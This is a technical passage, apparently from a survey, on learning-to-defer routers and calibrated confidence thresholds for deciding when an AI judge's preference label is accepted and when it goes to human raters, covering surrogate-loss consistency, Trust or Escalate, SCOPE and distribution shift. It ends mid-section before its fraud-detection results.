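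$$p_H = \frac{\sigma_\perp}{1 - \sigma_\perp}$$

A share of 0.44 gives back 0.8, apart from rounding. But if imperfect training leaves the share at 0.55, the estimate is 1.22, which is impossible for a probability. A human who is always right should get a share of 0.5, but the softmax allows shares above that.

In practice, the expert's estimated accuracy often exceeds 1. Verma and Nalisnick trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the rest. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images. After they capped these values at 1, the expected calibration error was still 7.58%.

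Their alternative trains separate yes-or-no classifiers for whether A is correct, whether B is correct, and whether the human is right. Each output passes through its own logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. This one-versus-all loss is also consistent, and its calibration error in the same experiment was 3.01%. The disadvantage is that the estimates for A and B no longer have to add up to 1.

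In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the impossible estimates to symmetry in the base loss rather than to the softmax. They proved that any surrogate of this form produces such estimates if its base loss treats all the options symmetrically. The class probabilities must add up to 1, but the human's competence is not part of that sum, so the loss should not treat the two identically. They use a softmax for the classes and a separate output for the human, which keeps both consistency and valid probabilities.

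For a labelling pipeline, this matters more than a small difference in benchmark accuracy. A router that overestimates human accuracy may still choose correctly when human labels are free, but request far too many of them when each costs 0.10.

### What consistency means

Papers use "consistent" for several different guarantees. In what follows, $R(h)$ is the true error rate of a system $h$, $S(h)$ is its expected surrogate loss, and $R^*$ and $S^*$ are the lowest values of each that any function of $x$ could reach.

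**Bayes consistency** is the property derived above. If a sequence of systems $h_1, h_2, \dots$ approaches the lowest surrogate loss, it also approaches the lowest error rate:

$$S(h_n) \to S^* \quad\text{implies}\quad R(h_n) \to R^*$$

But $S^*$ is the minimum over every function of $x$, however complicated, while a developer searches only a restricted set $\mathcal{H}$, such as the linear functions or the networks with a given design. If $\mathcal{H}$ doesn't contain the overall minimiser, Bayes consistency guarantees nothing about what training will find.

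**Realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistency** concerns the restricted set. If some system in $\mathcal{H}$ makes no errors, then every system in $\mathcal{H}$ that minimises the surrogate must also make none:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h) = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad R(\hat h) = 0 \;\text{ for every }\; \hat h \in \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} S(h)$$

The condition is strong because, in alignment data, both supervisors are sometimes wrong on the same example, and then no router can reach zero error. The property is useful mainly as a test. If a loss fails to find a perfect solution when one is available, it is hard to trust when the best solution is imperfect.

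An **$\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound** gives numbers for systems that have not reached the minimum. Let $R^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $S^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ be the lowest values within $\mathcal{H}$. The bound has the form

$$R(h) - R^*_{\mathcal{H}} + M_R \;\leq\; \Gamma\big(S(h) - S^*_{\mathcal{H}} + M_S\big)$$

where $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The terms $M_R$ and $M_S$ are minimizability gaps. Each measures how much better the developer could do by picking a different member of $\mathcal{H}$ for every input instead of one member for all of them. The gaps vanish when $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function, so a bound of this kind implies Bayes consistency.

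Such bounds can be weak. For several standard losses, $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{2t}$. The good router in the invented example gained 2 points of accuracy over the AI judge alone. The bound guarantees that a router loses less than that compared with the best rule only if its surrogate loss is within 0.0002 of the minimum, since $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0002} = 0.02$. A developer doesn't know the minimum, so can't check this. The bound covers the worst case, and real routers may do much better.

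Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtained tighter bounds for data with few near-ties between the best option and the runner-up. If the best option always leads by at least some fixed margin, the bound becomes linear instead of a square root, so halving the surrogate's excess loss halves the bound on the error.

### Losses that pass both tests

*Who Should Predict?* showed in 2023 that the cross-entropy and one-versus-all surrogates both fail the realizable test. Cross-entropy, for example, penalizes a model for not fitting examples that it rightly leaves to the human. When the human labels an example correctly, the loss is $-\log\sigma_y - \log\sigma_\perp$. The two shares cannot both be close to 1, so the loss is always at least $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, and it grows without limit as the model puts all its share on deferring. A model that can only draw straight boundaries may reduce this penalty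 by choosing a worse boundary for the examples it should handle itself.

Mozannar and colleagues replaced the sum of two logarithms with the logarithm of a sum:

$$-2\log\big(\sigma_y + \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_H = y\}\,\sigma_\perp\big)$$

When the human is right, the model can now divide its share between answering correctly and deferring in any proportion without increasing the loss. This loss passes the realizable test for linear models and many neural networks. On synthetic data with 30 features and a perfect linear solution, it came close to zero error, which none of the earlier methods did. On noisier data where the best possible error was 7.5%, training on 1,000 examples gave 17.8% error, versus 21.4% for the best earlier method and 11.2% for the exact solver. The new loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck, although it didn't in the perfectly solvable linear case.

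Mozannar and colleagues couldn't tell whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They started by rewriting the error count. Let $c$ be the cost of deferring, which is 1 if the human is wrong and 0 if the human is right. Then the deferral loss equals

$$c\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\} + (1-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y \text{ and } h(x)\neq\perp\}$$

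The system avoids a loss only if it predicts the correct label or defers when the human is right. Replacing each indicator with a smooth function gives a family of surrogates, which includes the 2023 loss up to a constant factor. Another surrogate in the family uses $1-\sigma$ in place of $-\log\sigma$ and has both properties for any deferral cost between 0 and 1, so the developer can account for the human's time.

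| Surrogate | Bayes-consistent | Passes the realizable test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, from Madras and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Cross-entropy, from Mozannar and Sontag | Yes | No |
| One-versus-all, from Verma and Nalisnick | Yes | No |
| Logarithm of a sum, from Mozannar and colleagues | Yes, proved in 2024 | Yes |
| The $1-\sigma$ version, from Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) | Yes | Yes |

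Neither property implies the other. The mixture-of-experts loss passes the realizable test, yet in Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiment it learned never to defer.

The practical gains in accuracy are small so far. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) compared six losses on three real datasets. Accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predictions of reoffending, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on images. These differences are mostly no larger than the variation between runs. Coverage differed much more. On hate speech, the model kept 45% of examples under one loss and 59% under another. A developer who picks a loss by accuracy alone could pay for many more human labels and gain almost no accuracy.

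### More than one expert

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended these results to several experts. The simplest case in alignment pipelines has two fixed supervisors, an AI judge and one pool of human raters. Here the cost-sensitive logistic loss from the previous section is Bayes-consistent and passes the realizable test, so this common design doesn't need a new loss.

With three or more fixed supervisors, their theorems require that at most one supervisor is right on any given example. Labelling data violates this condition badly. Suppose the supervisors are an AI judge, crowd workers and a specialist. If the AI judge is right on 90% of comparisons, crowd workers on 75%, and their errors are independent, those two are both right on 67.5%. Bayes consistency alone does not need this condition. In their paper on expert-conditional advice, Montreuil and colleagues prove a bound for any number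 of fixed supervisors whose costs lie between 0 and $C_0$. If the surrogate is within $u$ of its minimum, the expected cost is within $2\sqrt{C_0 u}$ of the lowest possible.

Coverage varied even more here than with one expert. On photographs of house numbers, Mao and colleagues trained a model jointly with a router that could defer to either of two simulated experts. With their loss, the system reached 96.1% accuracy and kept 27% of the images for the model, while with an earlier consistent loss it reached 95.8% and kept 79%. Neither loss added a penalty for deferring, so the objective did not discourage the extra use of experts.

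Even with a consistent surrogate, joint training can also get worse as experts are added. In the worked example, the surrogate divided every probability by 1.8. With three experts who are each right 80% of the time, it divides by 3.4, and the gap between answers A and B shrinks from 0.22 to 0.12. The order is still correct, but it is harder to learn from limited data. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by adding simulated experts who each specialised in five dog species. The whole system's accuracy fell even though every new expert improved the pool.

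Their remedy rewards only one expert on each example, the correct one with the highest current score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that training then pushes down the scores of all the other correct experts. A rare specialist whose score starts slightly lower may never catch up. They instead give each expert an independent output and use a separate softmax for the class probabilities. In tests on images of clothing, this beat the cross-entropy surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons. With a fixed AI judge, the design comes close to the separate predictors of correctness described earlier, which suggests that the simpler method has been underrated.

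### The assumptions in a labelling pipeline

These theorems all compare a system with the best rule for a given $x$ and given supervisors. They don't guarantee that this rule is good. If humans are no better than the AI judge on any group of examples the router can distinguish, a consistent router correctly learns never to defer to humans.

Consistency also assumes unlimited data, and two consistent methods can differ widely in accuracy when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate reached 70.1% accuracy. Training separate predictors for the model and the expert, which is also consistent, reached 62.3%.

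Mozannar and Sontag also prove a finite-sample bound on the excess error, which depends on how complex the classifier and the router are. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of examples the expert gets wrong grows, rather than the total number. With 5,000 comparisons and humans who are right 75% of the time, this term is as large as if the developer had 625 examples. The bound applies to a system that minimises the error count exactly, which is usually infeasible. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* derives similar bounds for systems trained on a surrogate.

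The theorems also assume that the router is trained and used on the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, the supervised model changes as it learns, so the comparisons that reach the router change too, even if the prompts stay the same. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a router that was optimal for the model's earlier answers will stay optimal for later ones. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy the router loses as a result.

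Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that standard training for learning to defer requires a human prediction on every training example. In their running example, a fraud-detection team's analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones hardest for the model. To produce the training data, the analysts would also have to review many purchases that they normally leave to the model.

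One way to handle missing human labels is to predict them. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the first set to predict when the human would err, and used its predictions on the second. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, against 95.1% for a method based on comparing confidence. But it sent 48% of images to the human, while the confidence method sent 21%.

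Leitão and colleagues answer that this fails when the examples with human labels are not a random sample. A developer who already uses a confidence threshold has human labels only where the AI judge was unsure. The developer must then guess the human's accuracy on the confident examples, which include some of the AI judge's worst errors. For the same reason, a developer cannot simply retrain a deferral system on the data it produces in operation.

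Other methods reduce the number of human labels:

- Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, use active learning, in which the algorithm selects the examples that humans should label.
- *No Need for Learning to Defer? (2025)* describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues that alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model. Its own proposal requires no training of a router and relies on conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled examples to decide how many candidate answers to keep.
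- *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts (2026)* lets experts change over time and learns only from the outcome of the option it chose.

In a labelling pipeline, this part of the objection is mostly about cost. Unlike a fraud team, the developer decides who labels what and can pay for human labels on a random sample. The developer may need a new sample whenever the supervised model changes substantially, which is expensive but possible.

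### Where the correct labels come from

The other half of the critique is harder to answer. Training also needs a correct label for every example, and Leitão and colleagues say this label must be independent of the humans whose competence the router is estimating. All the methods above still need some source of truth. Even the online method has to learn whether the chosen expert was right, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* states that "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth".

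Developers often use the majority vote of human raters as the correct label. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the rater being judged should be separate from the source of the correct label, as when one radiologist is judged against the consensus of three others. But for the hate-speech and chest X-ray data in their benchmark, the human label comes from one rater drawn at random from the group whose consensus is used as the correct label.

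This can reverse the ranking of supervisors. Take raters who are right 75% of the time and an AI judge that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors on a choice between two answers. A majority of three such raters is right 84.4% of the time. The measured accuracies are then:

| Reference label | One rater | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 75% | 90% |
| Majority of three raters, including this one | 81.3% | 77.5% |
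| Majority of three other raters | 67.2% | 77.5% |

When the rater's own vote counts towards the reference, the human appears to be better than the AI judge. A consistent router with no other information would learn to send every example to humans, and true accuracy would fall from 90% to 75%. More data would make this outcome more certain. Leaving the rater out of the panel correctly puts the AI judge ahead, but shrinks its lead from 15 points to about 10. With a penalty of 0.12 on AI labels, the smaller lead would change the router's choice from the AI judge to the human.

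Separate raters help only if their errors are independent. Suppose most people prefer the warm, wrong answer about the Moon. A panel of other raters will then mark that answer as correct, which credits the human who chose it and penalizes an AI judge that rejected it. The router therefore learns to send humans the comparisons on which warmth misleads them.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic or code with tests, provide correct labels that don't depend on raters. But a developer who fits a router on these tasks learns how competent the supervisors are only on these tasks. Leitão and colleagues describe a related problem in fraud detection, where the team learns whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through. A developer who uses the router for medical advice or research proposals is assuming that the same patterns of competence hold there, and the consistency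 theorems do not cover that assumption.

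## Finite-sample guarantees for accepting an AI label

The consistency theorems describe routers trained on unlimited data. Finite-sample guarantees require only a few hundred human labels, but they address the narrower question of how often accepted labels will be wrong if a developer accepts the AI judge's label whenever its confidence reaches some threshold. To estimate this, the developer has humans label a random sample of comparisons, called the calibration set, and counts how often they disagree with the AI judge above each threshold. However, a small sample can show few disagreements by luck.

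Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, build that luck into the method. The developer chooses a tolerated disagreement rate $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The method returns a threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$P(\text{AI label} = \text{human label} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

and this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. If several people labelled the same comparison, their majority vote counts as the human label.

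### Confidence from simulated raters

The method works with any confidence score, but a poor score leaves few labels to accept. Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times per comparison, each time showing it five past preferences from one human rater and asking it to predict that rater's choice. The confidence is the favoured answer's average probability across the five prompts. For the question about the Moon, if answer A's probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, the judge picks A with confidence 0.78.

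On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error to 0.095, from 0.217 when using the plain probability of its verdict. The error still fell to 0.113 when the researchers gave the example preferences random labels, so most of the gain may come from asking several times with varied prompts rather than from simulating people.

### Testing thresholds in order

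Suppose 500 calibration examples reach a given threshold, and humans disagree with the AI judge on 30 of them. The measured rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher. The test uses the largest rate that is still compatible with the count:

$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(500, R) \leq 30) \geq \delta\}$$

If 30 of 500 sampled examples are disagreements, the measured rate is 6%, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the upper bound on the true rate is about 8%. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a sample of 500 would show 30 or fewer disagreements less than 5% of the time. The sample therefore supports a 10% target but not a 7% target, even though the measured rate is below both.

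A developer who tests a hundred thresholds this way gets a hundred chances of a lucky pass. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of tests, which makes each one much harder to pass. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing. They start at the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first failure. With 1,000 invented calibration examples and a 10% target, the sequence might run as follows:

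| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 5.4% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 500 | 30 | 6.0% | 8.1% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 600 | 54 | 9.0% | 11.2% | Fail |

The developer settles on 0.85. The chance of settling on a threshold whose true rate exceeds the target is at most 5%, however many thresholds are on the list. To make that mistake, the developer would have to pass the first such threshold on the list, and that single test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time.

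Very strict thresholds can fail because they accept too few examples. Even with no disagreements, the bound falls below 10% only with at least 29 accepted examples, and below 1% only with at least 299.

The bound applies to all examples above the threshold taken together. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 100 examples, with 16 disagreements among them. This 16% rate exceeds the 10% target, but the batch is accepted because the easier examples keep the overall rate low enough. Whether the developer should accept it depends on how well humans would do on the same 100 examples, which the test doesn't measure.

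### Escalating the rest

Jung and colleagues run the test on a cascade of three judges: Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. Each judge receives only the comparisons on which the cheaper ones were not confident enough, and the method calibrates its threshold on comparisons filtered in the same way. Each test uses a third of $\delta$, so the chance that any of the three thresholds allows too much disagreement is at most $\delta$. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

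With $\delta = 0.1$, the cascade should meet its target in at least 90% of runs. Over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data, it did:

| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot conversations) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (a benchmark for judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The researchers also tried picking the loosest threshold whose measured rate was below the target, without allowing for luck. With this method, GPT-4-turbo met the target in only 47.5% of runs on TL;DR. Its coverage was only 2 points higher than the cascade's, so allowing for luck sacrifices little coverage here.

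The cascade can also agree with humans more often than its strongest model does alone. On ChatArena, GPT-4 agreed with humans 77.8% of the time when it judged every comparison. A version of the cascade with one simulated rater per judge accepted 77.6% of the comparisons and agreed with humans on 80.2% of those, at about a fifth of the cost.

In these experiments, nobody labels the comparisons that the last judge abstains on. A labelling pipeline would send them to human raters. At 55.7% coverage, the raters would have to label 44,300 of every 100,000 comparisons, which would take 1,772 hours at 25 an hour. Newer judges would probably leave fewer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web, and the system flags the case for human review only if the judge is still uncertain.

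The comparisons on which the cascade abstains are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 ChatArena comparisons. On average, 90.2% of raters agreed with the majority where the cascade accepted a label, and 81.5% where it abstained. This is reassuring about the confidence score, which picks out comparisons that people also find debatable. But it also means that a single rater's label is less reliable on the comparisons the cascade passes on.

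### SCOPE: more coverage, a weaker guarantee

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces both the confidence score and the test. It runs the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position. The score is the entropy of the average probability. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65 and the entropy is 0.65 out of a possible 0.69, so the comparison counts as very uncertain. If the judge gives 0.95 both times, the entropy is 0.20.

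The test then looks for the loosest threshold at which

$$\sum_{\text{accepted } i} (E_i - \alpha) \leq -1$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the human disagrees with the AI judge and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.10$, each agreement subtracts 0.1 from the sum and each disagreement adds 0.9. The 500 examples with 30 disagreements give 27 − 47 = −20, an easy pass. This rule tolerates up to 49 disagreements in 500, while the 95% bound tolerates 38.

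The extra room comes from a weaker guarantee. SCOPE aims to keep the error rate below 10% on average over all possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from any one set may give a higher error rate. In one test with a specialised 8-billion-parameter judge on the MT-Bench comparisons, the error rate averaged 9.8% over 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Part of that spread is noise in the test halves, but many individual calibrations must have exceeded 10%.

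At a 10% error target, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters kept 54.3% of comparisons on MT-Bench, 58.3% on Chatbot Arena and 93.5% on RewardBench, with average error rates just under 10%. On JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, mathematics and code, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge kept only 11.4%. Badshah and colleagues also ran the method of *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench, where its coverage was 17–23%, against 25–54% for SCOPE. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because they gave it a confidence score with only three possible values, which leaves almost no choice of threshold, and because its guarantee is stronger.

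SCOPE's proof also has a gap. It assumes that, at the chosen threshold, a new example has the same expected loss as the calibration examples. But the rule picks that threshold because the calibration examples did well at it, so a new example will tend to do slightly worse. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, treats this kind of problem, in which loosening the threshold can move the loss either way. The standard argument can then fail, and the error bound for a similar rule becomes

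$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the calibration set, and $K$ is the furthest the threshold can move, counted in examples, when the developer removes any one example from the set. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $n = 500$ and an average $K$ of 5, the correction is 1.8 points. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find that with $m$ candidate thresholds, the excess can be on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, which shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. SCOPE's average error stayed at or below the target in its own experiments, so the gap seems to matter little on those data.

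SCOPE needs few calibration labels. On Chatbot Arena, the Llama judge's coverage was 43.1% with 50 calibration examples, 55.7% with 200 and 58.4% with 1,000. Labeling 500 examples takes only 20 hours of human work, so a developer could recalibrate often during training.

### When confidence puts examples in the wrong order

Jung and colleagues move from strict to loose thresholds because disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* shows that this pattern doesn't always hold. With a Llama judge on Chatbot Arena, for example, raising the threshold on the simulated-rater score did not reliably raise agreement with humans.

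The proposed remedy is to learn the score with a small neural network, which takes in the judge's probabilities under many sets of example preferences and returns a single confidence. The network trains on pairs of comparisons, one where the judge agreed with the human and one where it didn't, and is penalized unless it scores the first higher by a margin $\gamma$. A wider margin is harder to achieve on the training pairs but makes the order more likely to hold on new ones. The paper proves a bound that includes both effects, and the training procedure adjusts $\gamma$ to balance them. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge on AlpacaEval, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 39% with simulated raters to 27% with the learned score. The network needs about 3,000 training examples in addition to the 500 for calibration.

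In a cascade with an 85% agreement target and $\delta = 0.1$, the results were:

| Data | Coverage, simulated raters | Coverage, learned score | Runs on target, simulated raters | Runs on target, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 38.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 56.4% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 47.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 36.9% | 46.9% | 51.6% |

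The learned score was better throughout, but the cascade still missed its target in about half the runs on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

That shortfall is puzzling, because a bad order should only reduce coverage. Fixed-sequence testing is valid for any order the developer sets in advance, provided the test stops at its first failure. Yet when the judges' plain probabilities were used as the confidence scores, the cascade accepted 58.6% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and met its target in none of 1,000 random splits. The theorem makes this result practically impossible, so the experiment probably departed from the procedure somewhere, which makes it better evidence about the ranking of examples than about the guarantee.

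Agreement with humans rises less reliably with confidence when the judge has to pick the best of many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared agreement at 20 confidence thresholds in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. For a Qwen judge on TL;DR, the higher threshold had lower agreement in 14% of the pairs of thresholds with five candidate summaries, and in 34% with twenty. Their method first cuts the candidates to a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability $1-\alpha$. It then picks from the shortlist or abstains, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ when the favourite is there. An accepted pick then matches the human one at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)$ of the time, or about 90% if both are 0.05. This combined guarantee requires the shortlist to miss the favourite less often as confidence rises.

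### Conformal sets and the router's own doubt

Li and colleagues build their shortlist by conformal prediction, which produces sets of candidate answers just large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses such sets to route examples. If the set holds a single label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it picks an expert based on each expert's past mistakes.

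The 90% applies to all the sets together, however, not to the labels the router accepts. In a choice between A and B, a set with both answers always contains the right one. If 60% of the sets contain both, the misses (up to 10% of all sets) must fall in the other 40%, so up to a quarter of the accepted labels can be wrong. This is why *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE control the error rate among accepted labels directly.

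*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the router's decision. The router can return "keep the AI label", "defer to the human", or both when it is uncertain which is better. An earlier version tested abstaining in uncertain cases and seeking a consensus between the two supervisors. The final paper reports safer decisions on tasks from image recognition to hate speech detection. In a labelling pipeline, the uncertain cases could go to a specialist. Like the trained routers described earlier, the method needs reference labels that show which supervisor was right.

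### The same distribution, on average

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption holds for random draws from one pool of comparisons, but not for examples that a router has already picked out for human labelling.

Some differences between calibration and test data do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and the cascade still met each target in at least 90% of runs. A change in difficulty does more harm. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on RewardBench for a 10% error rate and then used it on the harder Chatbot Arena, the error rate was between 15% and 20%, depending on the judge. A supervised model that learns to write subtler mistakes would likewise make its answers harder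 to judge.

A developer with a fixed dataset can avoid assumptions about future data. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) bounds the share of wrong labels in such a dataset, using AI labels for examples where the AI is confident and expert labels for the rest. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the method as using a small number of expert labels to set the threshold, and says the probability in the guarantee refers to the randomness of the labelling procedure. The error limit here applies to the whole dataset, including the expert labels, which the method counts as correct. If the AI judge labels 80% of the dataset and the limit is 5%, up to 6.25% of the AI's labels can therefore be wrong.

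Even under exchangeability, the guarantee covers only the average disagreement rate across accepted examples. It doesn't limit the chance of disagreement on a particular label, however confident the judge, or the rate on a particular topic. Suppose the 500 accepted examples contain 400 everyday questions with 10 disagreements and 100 medical questions with 20. The overall rate is still 6% and the threshold still passes at 10%, but a reward model trained on these labels would learn about medicine from examples where one label in five conflicts with the human one.

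The developer can test each topic separately, but this requires more calibration examples. To certify 20 topics at once with the same 5% risk of a mistake, the developer has to use $\delta = 0.0025$ for each test. If the true rate is 6% everywhere and the target is 10%, each topic needs more than 400 accepted calibration examples, or over 8,000 in total. The guarantees cover only the topics that the developer thought to separate.

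### Agreement with people who may be wrong

In all the experiments on AI judges above, an error means a disagreement with the human label. If raters make random mistakes, the method becomes too cautious. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the Llama judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 2.2%, although only 2.2% of the labels it still accepted were wrong by the original labels. With raters who are right 75% of the time, as in the invented example, even a perfect AI judge would agree with them only 75% of the time. No threshold would be likely to pass at a 10% error target, so the developer would send nearly everything to the weaker supervisor. Taking the majority of three such raters would raise the perfect judge's agreement only to 84.4%.

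Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose that, among the 500 accepted examples, humans and the AI judge both prefer a warm but wrong answer on 50, and that the AI judge is wrong in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The AI judge is then wrong on 70 examples, or 14%, but the test's upper bound on its error rate is about 8%. More human labels of the same kind would bring the bound closer to the 6% disagreement rate and still miss the 50 shared errors.

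## Benchmark experiments under distribution shift

A developer fits a router on one set of examples and then uses it on others. The router relies on estimates of human and AI competence, $p_H(x)$ and $p_{AI}(x)$, and a change in the data can make either estimate wrong. Fang and Nalisnick warn that a badly fitted router can jeopardise the whole workflow, because every example passes through it.

In the weak region of the invented example, humans are right 75% of the time and the AI judge 65%. If a change moves this difference by more than 10 points in the AI judge's favor, the AI judge becomes the better choice there, but a router that keeps using the old estimates will still send the whole region to humans.

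Sometimes the mix of examples changes but each supervisor stays equally competent on any given example. Estimates of their competence then go wrong mainly on the kinds of examples that were rare in the fitting data. In other cases the supervisors' competence changes, so the estimates can be wrong even on examples that resemble the fitting data.

| What changes | What goes wrong in the routing rule |
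|---|---|
| The inputs | Both estimates extrapolate to examples unlike the fitting data |
| Raters tire or improve | $p_H$ varies over time, but the router uses an average |
| New raters join | $p_H$ describes other people |
| A new AI judge replaces the old one | $p_{AI}$ is out of date, and so is the confidence threshold |
| The supervised model changes as it trains | The inputs move, and both competences can fall on examples that look the same |
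| The router moves from checkable to uncheckable examples | Both estimates may be wrong, and no correct labels exist to reveal it |

### Unfamiliar inputs

A trained router learns patterns from its training data, so on unusual inputs it could do worse than a simple threshold on the model's uncertainty. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* by comparing two trained deferral systems with five uncertainty measures on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. If a system defers the right images, its accuracy on the images it keeps should rise as it defers more.

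The trained systems ran into problems even on ordinary test images. As they deferred more images, their accuracy on the rest rose at first, but it began to fall once one system deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of them had learned a shortcut and deferred mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have misclassified them. When the researchers added visual noise, this system consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. The best method overall was SWAG, which estimates uncertainty by sampling several versions of a network's weights and measuring how much their predictions differ. But Monte Carlo dropout, another common measure of uncertainty, lowered accuracy on the kept images even without noise.

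The comparison left out human accuracy, because each deferral had a fixed penalty and the score counted only the images the model kept. It therefore tests how well a system predicts its own errors, but routing also depends on how accurate the human would be. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera absent from the training data, but did not analyse deferral any further because none of the models classified these acceptably. The right policy for such a camera is probably to send every image to a person, but the developer needs some warning that the images have changed.

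*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) adds a detector that compares each new case with the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a human. The developer can tune how unusual a case must be before it goes to the human, since the algorithm may still beat the human on cases that are only slightly unusual.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) develop this into a general principle that a system should switch its deferral policy when uncertainty is high. The experiments described here come from an earlier version, a master's thesis of the same title (Pearson, 2024), which tests two methods on bank account applications, some of them fraudulent.

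The first method fades out the router's estimates as examples become less familiar. A density model gives each example a familiarity score $d$ between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the AI's log-odds of being right by $d$, and pulls the human's log-odds towards that person's average:

$$\tilde g_H = d\,\hat g_H + (1-d)\log\frac{\bar p_H}{1-\bar p_H}$$

Here $\hat g_H$ is the router's estimate for this example, in log-odds, and $\bar p_H$ is the human's average accuracy. Suppose the router estimates a 97% chance that the AI is right and an 85% chance that the human is right, and the human's average accuracy is 75%. If the example is fully familiar, $d = 1$ and the router chooses the AI. At $d = 0.1$, the estimates become 59% for the AI and 76% for the human, so the router chooses the human.

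The second method uses a hard cutoff. If an example looks unlike the training data for every class, the system sends it to a human, preferably the one with the best average record. It uses the ordinary learning-to-defer method on all other examples.

Pearson corrupted 20% of the test applications with random noise and let each system send 40% of all applications to five simulated experts. The costs below are per 100 applications, so lower is better. A missed fraud costs far more than a false alarm.

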